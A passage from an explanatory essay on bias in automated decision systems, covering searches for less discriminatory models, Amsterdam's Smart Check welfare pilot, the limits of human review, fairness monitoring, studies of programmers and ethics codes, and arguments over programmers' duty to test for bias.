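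One simple search trains many versions of a model, using slightly different samples of the data or different random starting points, and keeps the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on a separate set of cases. It was tested on two well-known datasets. On the American income data, picking the best of 100 models reduced the gap by 4.5 percentage points for one type of model and by 0.6 to 1.7 points for the others. Predictions also became slightly better for one type. On a set of 1,000 German credit records, where the original gap was small, the search made no significant difference. These gains are modest, but the method takes few resources and an applicant's group does not affect their score.

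Finding the best model is much harder. Laufer and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a fairer and equally good model exists is NP-hard, so no known method is quick in every case. However, they show that a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model close to the best. In practice the obstacle is usually limited data. In the income tests, the model that looked fairest during the search was also the fairest on new data between 30% and 73% of the time, depending on the type of model. In the German data, it was the fairest less than 2% of the time. A company that searches honestly will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves fairer, and Laufer and colleagues argue against punishing it for that.

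A similar problem arises in court, where a rejected applicant's expert who has the records of past applicants can nearly always produce a model that beats the company's on those records, if only by memorising them. Laufer and colleagues would therefore ask whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to do better on future applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether an alternative exists. It counts only models that are at least as accurate for each group, which would exclude levelling down of accuracy. The test assumes there is no such model unless the data show otherwise, so scarce data will tend to favour the company.

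Emily Black and colleagues argued in 2023 that a company should have to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model, instead of leaving that search to the people it rejects. The measured gains support making this search, but they don't guarantee that it will find a large improvement.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Most of this evidence comes from old datasets, where the results affected no one, but Amsterdam tried to reduce bias in a system it meant to use. In June 2025 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the project, based on the city's documents, code and test results. The magazine's account is available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

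When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can refer it to investigators. They may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials hoped it would reduce bias and lead to fewer investigations, with a higher share of them justified.

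The programmers used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, though the city admitted that the label, "investigation worthy", was partly subjective. More than half of these cases had the label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice.

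The city judged fairness by the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and other measures for the first model.

| | Dutch nationals | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
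| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

By the city's standard, the model was biased against people without Dutch nationality, whom it wrongly flagged about 30% more often. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. Measured by precision, the bias ran the other way, as in the COMPAS dispute. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

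The programmers then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants labelled worthy of investigation and Western applicants labelled not worthy of it, and more weight to the other two combinations. This nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the test data. However, the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, grew.

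From June to August 2023 the city used the model on about 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others.

Nobody knows why the bias reversed. A low cut-off could explain the extra investigations, because the training data contained far more suspicious cases than real life, but it would not explain the reversal. Chance may have played some part. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% difference would give a z-score of about 1.8, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The results do show that reweighting equalised the rates on one set of applications but not on the next.

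In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model.

Others had opposed it from the start. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some inputs, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave groups such as migrant women unprotected. He objected more deeply to judging people by what others had done in the past, a problem that a successful pilot would not have resolved. He suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled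 to welfare and hadn't applied.

Stopping did not make the process fair, because applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. According to the Pulitzer Center account, the city repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Still, there was little reason to keep the model, since it had failed at its main task as well as on fairness. The decision would have been harder if the model had been as biased as the caseworkers but more accurate.

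### Can a human reviewer correct the rest?

Smart Check never rejected anyone by itself. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, an employee would check the applications it flagged. Many organisations rely on a safeguard like this, but it cannot prevent innocent applicants from being investigated, because the check happens only after they are flagged. In hiring, a recruiter who reviews only the applicants selected by a screening algorithm will never see the qualified people it rejected.

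Reviewers also tend to follow the advice they get. In 2025 researchers at the University of Washington asked 528 online participants to choose between job candidates of different races. Participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates when they had no advice or advice from an unbiased system. When the system favoured one race, they chose the candidates it recommended up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of language models and workplace questions, cites this finding and recommends that employers test a model's advice before using it, even when a person makes the final decision.

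The participants were not professional recruiters with their own jobs at stake, and the 90% applies to the most biased advice. But evidence from real workplaces is consistent with this result. Doctors barely corrected the hospital software's choice of patients, and British inspectors found that some police investigators did not know a face recognition match was only a lead.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), University of Michigan researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier to justify using faulty systems, because an agency can point to the human who supposedly catches the errors. Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm.

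People and software can do better together than either alone. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) cites medical research in which software helped doctors make more accurate diagnoses. Reviewers are most likely to improve on a system's decisions if they have information it lacks, enough time, and the authority to overrule it. An employer can test whether reviewers help by inserting known mistakes into their work and counting how many they catch. It can also have them judge a random sample of cases, including rejected ones, before they see the system's score.

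### Monitoring after release

Amsterdam found the reversed bias because it kept measuring during the pilot. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates this kind of monitoring. The user sets a standard, such as a maximum gap in selection rates, and the program recalculates the rates as decisions come in and raises an alarm when the gap exceeds the limit. It can use all past decisions or only those from a recent period, and using a recent period makes sudden changes easier to see.

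Early results can be misleading when there are few cases, so the program can blend them with an expected rate:

smoothed rate = (people selected + *k* × expected rate) / (people judged + *k*)

Suppose the expected rate is 40% and *k* is 50. If the screen selects one of the first ten applicants from group B, the raw rate is 10% but the smoothed rate is 35%. If it selects ten of the first 100, the smoothed rate falls to 20%. A larger *k* prevents more false alarms but also delays real ones.

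In one demonstration, Baumeister and colleagues tracked content moderation in Google's Play Store during December 2025. Software made over 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. A monthly average would have hidden this pattern. However, a difference in automation does not show that anyone was treated unfairly.

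A company can measure selection rates immediately, but it can measure error rates only once outcomes are known, and a lender may need years to learn who repaid. Experimental loans and reassessments of rejected applicants can supply some of the missing outcomes. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a company tests an unbiased system every week at the usual 5% threshold, and the weeks are independent, it has a 93% chance of at least one alarm in a year. It therefore needs a stricter threshold, or a rule that a gap must persist before anyone acts on it. It also has to decide in advance who will investigate an alarm and who has the authority to switch the system off.

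## Does awareness make programmers build fairer systems?

Tests and remedies for bias help only if programmers use them, so many people want to make programmers more aware of bias through training, reminders or a code of ethics, or to hire people who are more likely to notice it. The evidence so far suggests that awareness helps less than good data and a workplace where people can act on what they notice.

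### An experiment with 400 programmers

The most direct evidence comes from *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), in which about 400 machine learning engineers each built a model to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of facts that appear on a job application. About 80% of the engineers were in a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, and the rest were freelancers with nearly four years' experience on average. The data came from an international survey of adult skills. The engineers then applied their models to 20,000 new people, whose real scores the researchers knew.

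Chance decided which of four conditions each engineer worked under:

| Training data | Help |
|---|---|
| Biased | None |
| Representative | None |
| Biased | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Biased | The reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting the data |

The biased data contained true scores for an unrepresentative set of people. In the experiment's registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the sample as fitting stereotypes about who is good at maths, to the disadvantage of women. Suppose, for example, that men and women both average 260 points in the population, but the women in the sample average only 240. A model trained on this sample will underestimate women's scores, even though every score in it is correct.

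The researchers measured bias by comparing the predictions with people's real scores and by running a paired test on gender. Gender was one of the inputs, so they could change it directly instead of relying on names.

Students earned grades for accuracy, and freelancers earned prizes for it. Because the 20,000 test cases were representative, an engineer who corrected for the skewed training sample could expect a better result. Many workplaces offer no such reward, since their test data have the same gaps as their training data.

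Cowgill and colleagues found that biased predictions came mostly from biased data. About a third of the benefit of better data was indirect and came from engineers putting more effort into their models. If better data reduced the underestimate of women by nine points, for example, about six would come from the data themselves and three from the extra effort. The researchers suggest that engineers with better data worked harder because an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good.

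The researchers also randomly varied the rewards, using two pass marks and two levels of extra credit. These differences had more effect on engineers with representative data. An employer who offers a bonus for a better model but supplies skewed data may therefore gain little.

### Reminders and technical advice

The reminder made the models more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance, not bias. Leaving aside differences between people that no model could predict, the two are related like this:

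average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the predictions lean in one direction, and variance is how widely they scatter. The next table uses invented numbers for predictions about women.

| | Average underestimate | Typical scatter | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 points | 20 points | 100 + 400 = 500 |
| Less scatter | 10 points | 15 points | 100 + 225 = 325 |
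| Less bias | 5 points | 20 points | 25 + 400 = 425 |

The reminder worked mostly like the change in the second row, which makes the model much more accurate but leaves women ten points too low. A manager who looked only at accuracy would prefer that model to the one in the third row, which has half the bias. Presumably the reminder made engineers more careful in general but didn't specify what to fix.

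The guide explained ways to correct an unrepresentative sample, such as giving more weight to the kinds of people it has too few of. Engineers who understood the advice reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

The guide may not work for everyone, even if they read it properly. Programmers were chosen at random to receive it, but those who understood it may have been better programmers to begin with. On the other hand, a short document is not much training, especially for bootcamp participants with an average of 1.2 years' work experience, and a course with practice and feedback might do better. A reminder is easy to give, but its value is hard to judge because Cowgill and colleagues' four-page summary doesn't include the size of these effects.

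### Does it matter who the programmers are?

The engineers also took an implicit association test on gender and careers, a timed sorting task meant to reveal how strongly a person links the two. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers or people with low bias scores on this test wrote less biased code. VentureBeat first reported that the study showed white men were the worst at reducing bias, then corrected its headline and text.

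The result provides little evidence about Black or Latino engineers, who made up only about 5% of the sample, or around 20 people spread over four conditions.

Engineers from the same group did tend to make the same mistakes, however. This was clearest for gender, with two men's models more likely to be wrong in the same way. It matters if a company averages the predictions of two models. If the models are equally accurate, then:

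variance of the average = variance of one model × (1 + correlation) / 2

Averaging a man's model with a woman's improved the predictions more than averaging two men's, because the man's and woman's errors were less correlated. For example, if two models' errors each have a variance of 400 and a correlation of 0.8, averaging the models only reduces the variance to 360. If the errors are uncorrelated, it falls to 200.

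But averaging cannot remove a mistake that both models share. If each model scores women ten points too low, the average will also be ten points too low. The finding is good evidence that mixed groups of programmers can make more accurate predictions, but weaker evidence that they make fairer predictions. Most teams also build one model together instead of averaging several.

A mixed team may know things that a uniform one does not. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed a developer whose image captioning product often misidentified celebrities from certain countries. The obvious remedy was to add more photos of them, but nobody on the team knew what all these people looked like. The developer could recognise Beyoncé but not a star from Taiwan. Holstein and colleagues think more diverse hiring may help, but no team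 can know every culture that a global product reaches.

### Does a code of ethics change decisions?

Professional societies publish codes of ethics partly to guide decisions at work. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large computing society, affected the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. A random half read that the company's culture was built on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code. The others read only that the culture was built on strong ethical standards.

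Everyone then considered 11 scenarios and chose between two actions, or answered that they were unsure. In one, they could take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. About 84% of professionals in both groups chose to stay. Another scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when they detected an emissions test. Among professionals, 43% of those who saw the code and 38% of those who did not were willing to write the cheating software. No scenario produced a statistically significant difference between those who saw the code and those who did not, among either students or professionals.

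This is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. Both groups had just read that ethics mattered to their employer, so the experiment compared the ACM code with a general appeal to ethics, not with no mention of ethics. There were also only about 50 professionals in each group, and a comparison of that size will usually miss any effect smaller than about 27 percentage points. In the scenario about a responsibility to report, 71% of professionals who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 59% of those who did not. The true effect could plausibly be from −6 to +31 points.

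A questionnaire also measures only what people expect to do. McNamara and colleagues note that a code can give employees a reason to refuse an unethical request, but an invented scenario with no boss and no deadline can hardly test that. None of the scenarios they took from programmers' online discussions was about bias. Most of the experiments they cite from other fields found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, though some found no effect. Showing programmers the ACM code once, without any enforcement, probably doesn't change their decisions much, though a smaller benefit is still possible.

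A side result may be more useful to teachers. None of the 19 students who mentioned recognising the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from seeing how their own choices resemble a famous scandal. But students who follow such news may also care more about ethics. An instructor could test the idea by telling the story to a random half of a class first.

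### What stops programmers who already care?

Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people on teams that build machine learning products and surveyed another 267. They deliberately approached teams whose products had been in the news for bias, so the interviewees were probably more motivated than most. Many had put a lot of time into fairness, often on their own initiative, but most got no reward for it at work. In the survey, only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness high priority, and 36% said it gave fairness no priority.

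Most of these people already believed that bias exists. About half of those asked said their team had already found a possible fairness problem, and 80% of the rest suspected they had missed some. They were less sure how to look for problems. Many interviewees learned of serious ones only from customers or the press. One engineer said you find out when "someone raises hell online".

Teams often lacked the data to test for bias. One team working on automated hiring built a tool to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but found it too unreliable to use. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, 2021) worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams, several of which considered testing their products on data from their own colleagues. One participant pointed out that this would cover only "people who type like us".

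Commercial pressure affected even the choice of what to measure. One team in that study was building a system to detect fraudulent payments. The fraud specialists wanted it strict, while the business side did not want to flag nearly every client. The team let its customer, the money-transfer company, choose the measure, and nobody had consulted the people whose payments the system might wrongly flag.

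The teams were also short of time. Madaio and colleagues held two 90-minute workshops with each of seven teams, two to six weeks apart, to plan tests that compare groups. They encouraged the teams to keep planning between workshops, but none had discussed it again by the second. The participants had volunteered for a study of fairness and had already attended one workshop on it, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

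Practitioners interviewed in the past year or so describe similar obstacles. The 22 in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) had trouble applying academic definitions of fairness and lacked tools that suited their work. Based on 26 interviews across 23 countries, *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) calls for teams to agree on definitions and measures with the people concerned, and to make fairness a formal part of development. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), practitioners describe their companies' fairness efforts as fragmented and often at odds with deadlines and budgets. Several wanted outside standards, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, partly because they were tired of justifying the work.

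Small groups of volunteers can't show how common these problems are. Still, people describe much the same difficulties as in 2018, even though free fairness toolkits have been available for years. Nepomuceno and Petrillo found that researchers in this field rarely work with industry, which may be part of the reason.

### Which kinds of support help?

The evidence is strongest for better data, because Cowgill and colleagues assigned it at random and bias fell. Practitioners also tend to try it first. In Holstein and colleagues' survey, 73% of respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem had collected more training data.

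More time probably helps, but the evidence is indirect. Engineers with good data chose to work longer, and the extra effort explained part of the improvement. The researchers did not give some engineers more time than others, so nobody knows what an extra week would achieve for a team with poor data.

Another option is to require fairness checks. Madaio, Stark and colleagues developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). Fairness work at these companies mostly depended on a few committed individuals. One participant felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" for speaking up, and others worried that doing so could hurt their careers. Some hoped that a checklist would let people raise concerns without looking like troublemakers, because asking would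 be part of the job.

The checklist includes questions for teams to discuss before they design anything, such as who might be harmed and how. It has no numerical targets because some participants feared that teams would find ways to meet a number without making the product fairer. Others worried that colleagues would tick the boxes and consider the system fair.

Checklists have had mixed results in other fields. After hospitals introduced surgical checklists, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns, and surgeons were more likely to listen. But airline pilots sometimes skipped items they thought repeated other checks, and this contributed to several crashes in the 1980s. Madaio and colleagues did not measure whether their fairness checklist helps teams build fairer systems.

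*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) describes a structured search for possible unfairness in two organisations. The search raised concerns that had received little attention, and in both organisations it led staff to reconsider their use of generative AI in recruitment and think about other tools. Staff also judged some of the hazards unlikely or already partly under control. A required step can therefore reveal overlooked problems, but two cases without a comparison group cannot show how often anyone fixes them.

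It also matters whether anybody can delay a release when a check finds a problem. Participants in the checklist study called this being the "stop-ship person", and few wanted the role without their employer's backing. One said that teams at their company used to release products despite accessibility problems for disabled users, but later held products back until they had fixed the problems. Participants thought fairness would need the same support from senior managers.

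The administrator who reported the problem at St George's had no such support, whereas the official in charge of Amsterdam's welfare project was able to stop it. Authority is not always enough, though. British police leaders raised their face recognition threshold, then lowered it again under pressure.

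## Is the duty the programmer's, and what does it include?

Unlike the official who stopped Amsterdam's welfare project, most programmers have no authority to halt a release, so it is less obvious that they, and not only their employers, have a duty to look for bias. A duty here means something a person ought to do, whether or not they would be legally liable for neglecting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that people often confuse responsibility with legal liability, which is narrower.

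### The argument for a duty

The case for a duty has five factual premises and a moral one:

1. Automated decision systems can do serious harm by treating groups unequally, and programmers can foresee this.
2. Programmers can detect much of the harm by testing.
3. The people whom the system judges usually cannot detect it.
4. The system repeats its mistakes on everyone it judges.
5. Testing costs little compared with the harm.
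6. Anyone who builds something that may seriously harm others, and can cheaply find out whether it does when those others cannot, ought to find out.

If all six are true, programmers ought to test their systems and do what they can about the results.

Geoffrey Franglen might have said in 1979 that nobody had warned him about biased software, but nobody who builds a hiring or medical system can say that after the cases of St George's, Amazon and the hospital software. The third premise is also strong, because a gap between groups shows up only across many decisions, and a rejected applicant sees only one. Joe Collier could test the St George's program because he worked there.

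Human prejudice also harms many people, but it varies from one decision-maker to the next. Suppose ten employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same screening program and it produces the same result each time, the chance that all ten reject her is 20%.

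The fifth premise is the weakest. Comparing selection rates may take an afternoon if the data exist, but reassessing hundreds of rejected applicants is expensive, and a small company may never have enough cases to detect a moderate gap. A programmer therefore owes more testing when more is at stake, so a program that decides who gets medical care needs more than one that suggests films.

We don't usually think that an engineer who notices a crack in a bridge may keep quiet because the builder is the client. That judgment counts against rejecting the moral premise on the grounds that programmers owe good work to their employer and only the employer owes anything to the public. The premise applies to whoever can find out, whatever their job title, which may include a manager or a customer.

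### What the professional codes ask

The ACM's 2018 code requires computing professionals to act against discrimination and to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. They should not release a system whose risks they can't reliably predict unless they reassess those risks often. They should also report signs of danger, and may have to go outside the organisation if its leaders do nothing, though the code warns that careless accusations do harm too. Under the Software Engineering Code, which the ACM wrote with the IEEE Computer Society in the 1990s, engineers should approve software only if they have good reason to think it is safe and properly tested, and managers should not punish people for raising ethical concerns.

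Neither code explains how to look for bias. Standard 7003-2024, from the engineering association IEEE (2024), gives more practical guidance on how to choose data for checking a system, how to state the limits within which the system has been validated, and how to stop users from misreading its results. IEEE's working group says the standard centres on a "bias profile". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the work involves identifying the people affected and documenting what the team considered. For the hiring screen, a profile might record that the company tested it on applicants for sales and engineering jobs, that the label for group B was unreliable, and that nobody should use it to choose apprentices.

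These documents are voluntary, and showing programmers the ACM code made no detectable difference to their choices in the experiment described earlier. More realistically, a programmer who wants another week for testing can cite a published standard instead of relying on personal opinion.

### Design decides who else can take responsibility

The business ethicist Kirsten Martin argues in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* that the makers of an algorithm also decide how much of a decision is left to other people. If they design it so that nobody else can take responsibility, they should answer for its effects in use. Suppose one version of the hiring screen shows recruiters the CVs it ranked low and the reasons, while another deletes those CVs. Recruiters using the second version can't catch its mistakes, because of a choice its designers made. Martin adds in *Designing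 Ethical Algorithms* that developers who make a system inscrutable may be volunteering to be accountable for it.

This is a good answer to makers who say that their software is only a tool. But they could respond by adding an "override" button and considering the matter closed. Since reviewers tend to follow the advice they get, a maker who relies on human review should have evidence that the reviewers catch mistakes. Martin writes mainly about companies, so her argument doesn't show how much of the duty falls on the individual programmer.

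### "I only built one part of it"

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies them to machine learning. One is "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The others are treating software errors as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it.

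More people and companies are involved now than in 1996. One company may train a language model, a second build a CV screen on it, and a third write the job description it uses. The bias might come from the combination. David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for a study published in 2023, and many did not think questions about harm were theirs to answer. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), the study found that people take responsibility only for the parts they control and may ignore harm elsewhere. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment. Developers interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) wanted to prevent harm but still left the main responsibility to their users.

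However, sharing a task does not remove each person's duty. If two mechanics are both supposed to check a car's brakes and each assumes the other did, both are at fault when the brakes fail. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. In the hiring example, only the first company can say when the language model changed. The second can test its screen on CVs from many employers, and the third can test it on real applicants. Each company has a duty to run different tests, and whoever combines the parts has to test the whole system.

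The objection is right that a programmer who tested one part carefully may not be to blame for a bias that appeared only when someone else combined that part with another. Within a single company, too, responsibility shared between teams and levels of management can become so diluted that no one is answerable, according to *No One to Blame* (2026). A company can guard against this by naming one person, before release, who must approve the tests.

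### "I followed the specification"

Programmers may have no say over the label, no access to data about race or sex, and a deadline set by somebody else. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so a programmer without that data has no duty to produce a false negative rate for each group. But they can still ask for the data and write down that nobody ran the test. This note is useful because a manager who sees no mention of bias in a test report may assume that someone checked and found none.

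Following a specification is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because specifications leave many decisions open. Whoever carries out an instruction to "predict which patients need extra care" has to choose whether to use cost or illness as the label, even if nobody asked them to make that decision.

### "The public should choose the standard"

Programmers have no special authority to decide whose losses should count for more in a fairness standard, and they are not a representative sample of the people affected. On this view, a programmer who changes a system to fit their own idea of fairness imposes a private policy on everyone else.

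That is a good reason for programmers not to choose alone, but not a reason to avoid testing. Legislators and welfare recipients can't choose between error rates that nobody has measured. A programmer can report several rates, explain in plain language who gains and loses under each, and leave the choice to someone with a better claim to make it. If nobody chooses, the software's default settings determine the balance of errors, and the public has no more say than before.

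### "It's still fairer than people"

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues gave this objection its best-known support in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a model on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to predict which defendants would miss their court dates if released. In their simulation, using these predictions to decide whom to jail could have cut missed court dates by about 25% with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by about 42% with no increase in missed dates. It could also have reduced racial disparities in who was jailed while keeping most of the gain.

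Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. The researchers estimated this partly by comparing strict and lenient judges who handled similar cases, so the figures are less certain than they look. The figures also assume that everyone would follow the model. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly, and that the change faded as judges returned to their old habits.

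In later work on New York, David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull estimated that about two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants came from judges treating people with the same risk differently. They then found that a model that did not use race recommended release for white defendants about 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested. A model can therefore predict better than judges and still repeat their unfairness. Some vendors claim that their software eliminates human bias, but this is often untrue, according to the Blog of the APA (2023), a site run by American philosophers.

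The duty to test holds despite the objection, because only a test can show that a system is fairer than the people it would replace. But the objection does affect what to do with the results. If human staff wrongly reject 40% of qualified applicants from a group and a new screen wrongly rejects 25%, keeping the staff until the screen is perfect would hurt the people the test was meant to protect. A fair comparison requires testing both the staff and the screen, as Amsterdam did with its caseworkers, and includes the option of improving the screen first.

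### "The real question is whether it should exist"

In 2018 Julia Powles and Nissenbaum called the effort to "solve" bias in AI a seductive diversion, because it draws attention away from whether a system should be built at all. Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin made the point in a 2019 satire. They described an algorithm that selects old people to be turned into food, then improved it until it was fair, accountable and transparent.

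The satire works because equal treatment is clearly not enough. But it is an argument against testing only for bias, and a programmer who must ask who could be hurt also has to consider the system's purpose. Testing can also help people who oppose a system. In Amsterdam, critics had objected to a project on principle, and measured results gave the city a reason to stop it.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what a test for bias can and cannot prevent. According to NL Times (2020), from 2012 the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they made mistakes in their paperwork or paid too little towards childcare. It stopped their benefits without giving reasons and demanded back what it had already paid. Dual nationality was grounds for suspicion. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands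 of parents.

Officials used software to select some of the parents they examined. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes a self-learning model that scored applications for risk and used Dutch citizenship as one of its inputs. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not show them why a score was high.

Anyone with access to the list of inputs could have seen that it included citizenship. The programmers could have proposed removing it, compared how often the model flagged Dutch and foreign parents, and reported the result. Others were also warned. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of a group of families, and Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's legal advisers, wrote a memo arguing that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice.

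No programmer could have changed the rule that turned a small mistake into a ruinous debt. Officials demanded that parents repay the whole benefit under their reading of the law, and the highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019. A model that flagged every nationality equally would have led to the same injustice for a different mix of parents. The first parliamentary inquiry found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges all contributed to the injustice (summarised in Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020)). Van Nispen (2024), who chaired the second inquiry, said when presenting its report that all three branches of the state had been blind.

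Most of the people who answered for the benefits scandal had not made the decisions. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 (Dutch News, 2023), and prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The state is still paying compensation. On 25 November 2026 a court published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one victim, according to parliamentary questions from Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. The finance ministry has also compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, according to insiders quoted in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Better records of why officials had picked each parent might have made the victims easier to identify.

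### What would a careful programmer do?

The law of negligence offers a useful comparison, because it asks what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

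Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hiring screen has a serious hidden fault, which would wrongly deny 100 people an interview, and that each person would lose £5,000 as a result. A test with an 80% chance of catching the fault prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 × £5,000 = £40,000. If the test costs £20,000, a careful company runs it. If ten employers of the same size will use the screen, the expected benefit rises to £400,000, while the cost of testing hardly changes.

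The formula can understate the harm that bias causes. When a biased system rejects an applicant, someone else usually gets the interview, so the total financial loss to society may be small even though the applicant has suffered an injustice. And if the formula counted only lost earnings, it would give less protection to people who earn less. It is most useful for showing that skipping a cheap test of a widely used system is very hard to justify.

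A careful programmer can't do everything on every project, so the duty makes more sense as a series of steps. Each step takes more work than the one before it and therefore needs a stronger reason.

| Step | For the hiring screen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Who loses if it is wrong? Who decided which past applicants were "qualified"? Should software do this at all? | Always |
| Test | Compare selection and error rates between groups, and run paired tests | Whenever the decision matters to the person and data are obtainable |
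| Record | Write down the data, the results and the tests nobody could run | Always |
| Report | Tell someone who can delay the release, in writing | When a test fails, or an important one is impossible |
| Refuse or escalate | Decline to approve the screen, or go to senior managers or a regulator | When the harm is serious, the evidence is good and nobody acts |

The last step, going outside the organization, is the most controversial. After the administrator at St George's reported the problem and his manager told him to keep quiet, two more years passed before Collier saw the scores. Up to about 120 applicants may have lost interviews in that time. That is a strong reason to go to the Commission for Racial Equality, but the administrator could have lost his job for it, and he had already done more than the senior committee that approved the program. It seems fair to say that going to the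 Commission would have been admirable, and that his manager, who risked far less by acting, deserves most of the blame.

The duty therefore can't rest on programmers alone. Managers control time, budgets and careers, so they owe programmers the means to test and protection when they report a problem. They also have to decide who can stop a release. The organisation that develops the system should test it on more than one customer's data, disclose what it has not tested, and warn customers when the system changes. The deployer chooses whether to use the system and for what. It has to test the system on its own applicants, keep monitoring it, and should give people a way to challenge decisions. A deployer that buys a screening system without asking for test results has neglected its own duty, even if the developer also neglected one.

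### When an AI model writes the code

Many programmers now ask a language model to write the code, and people who can't program can do the same. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) call the result a responsibility gap, because the user may never see the choices that make a system fair or unfair.

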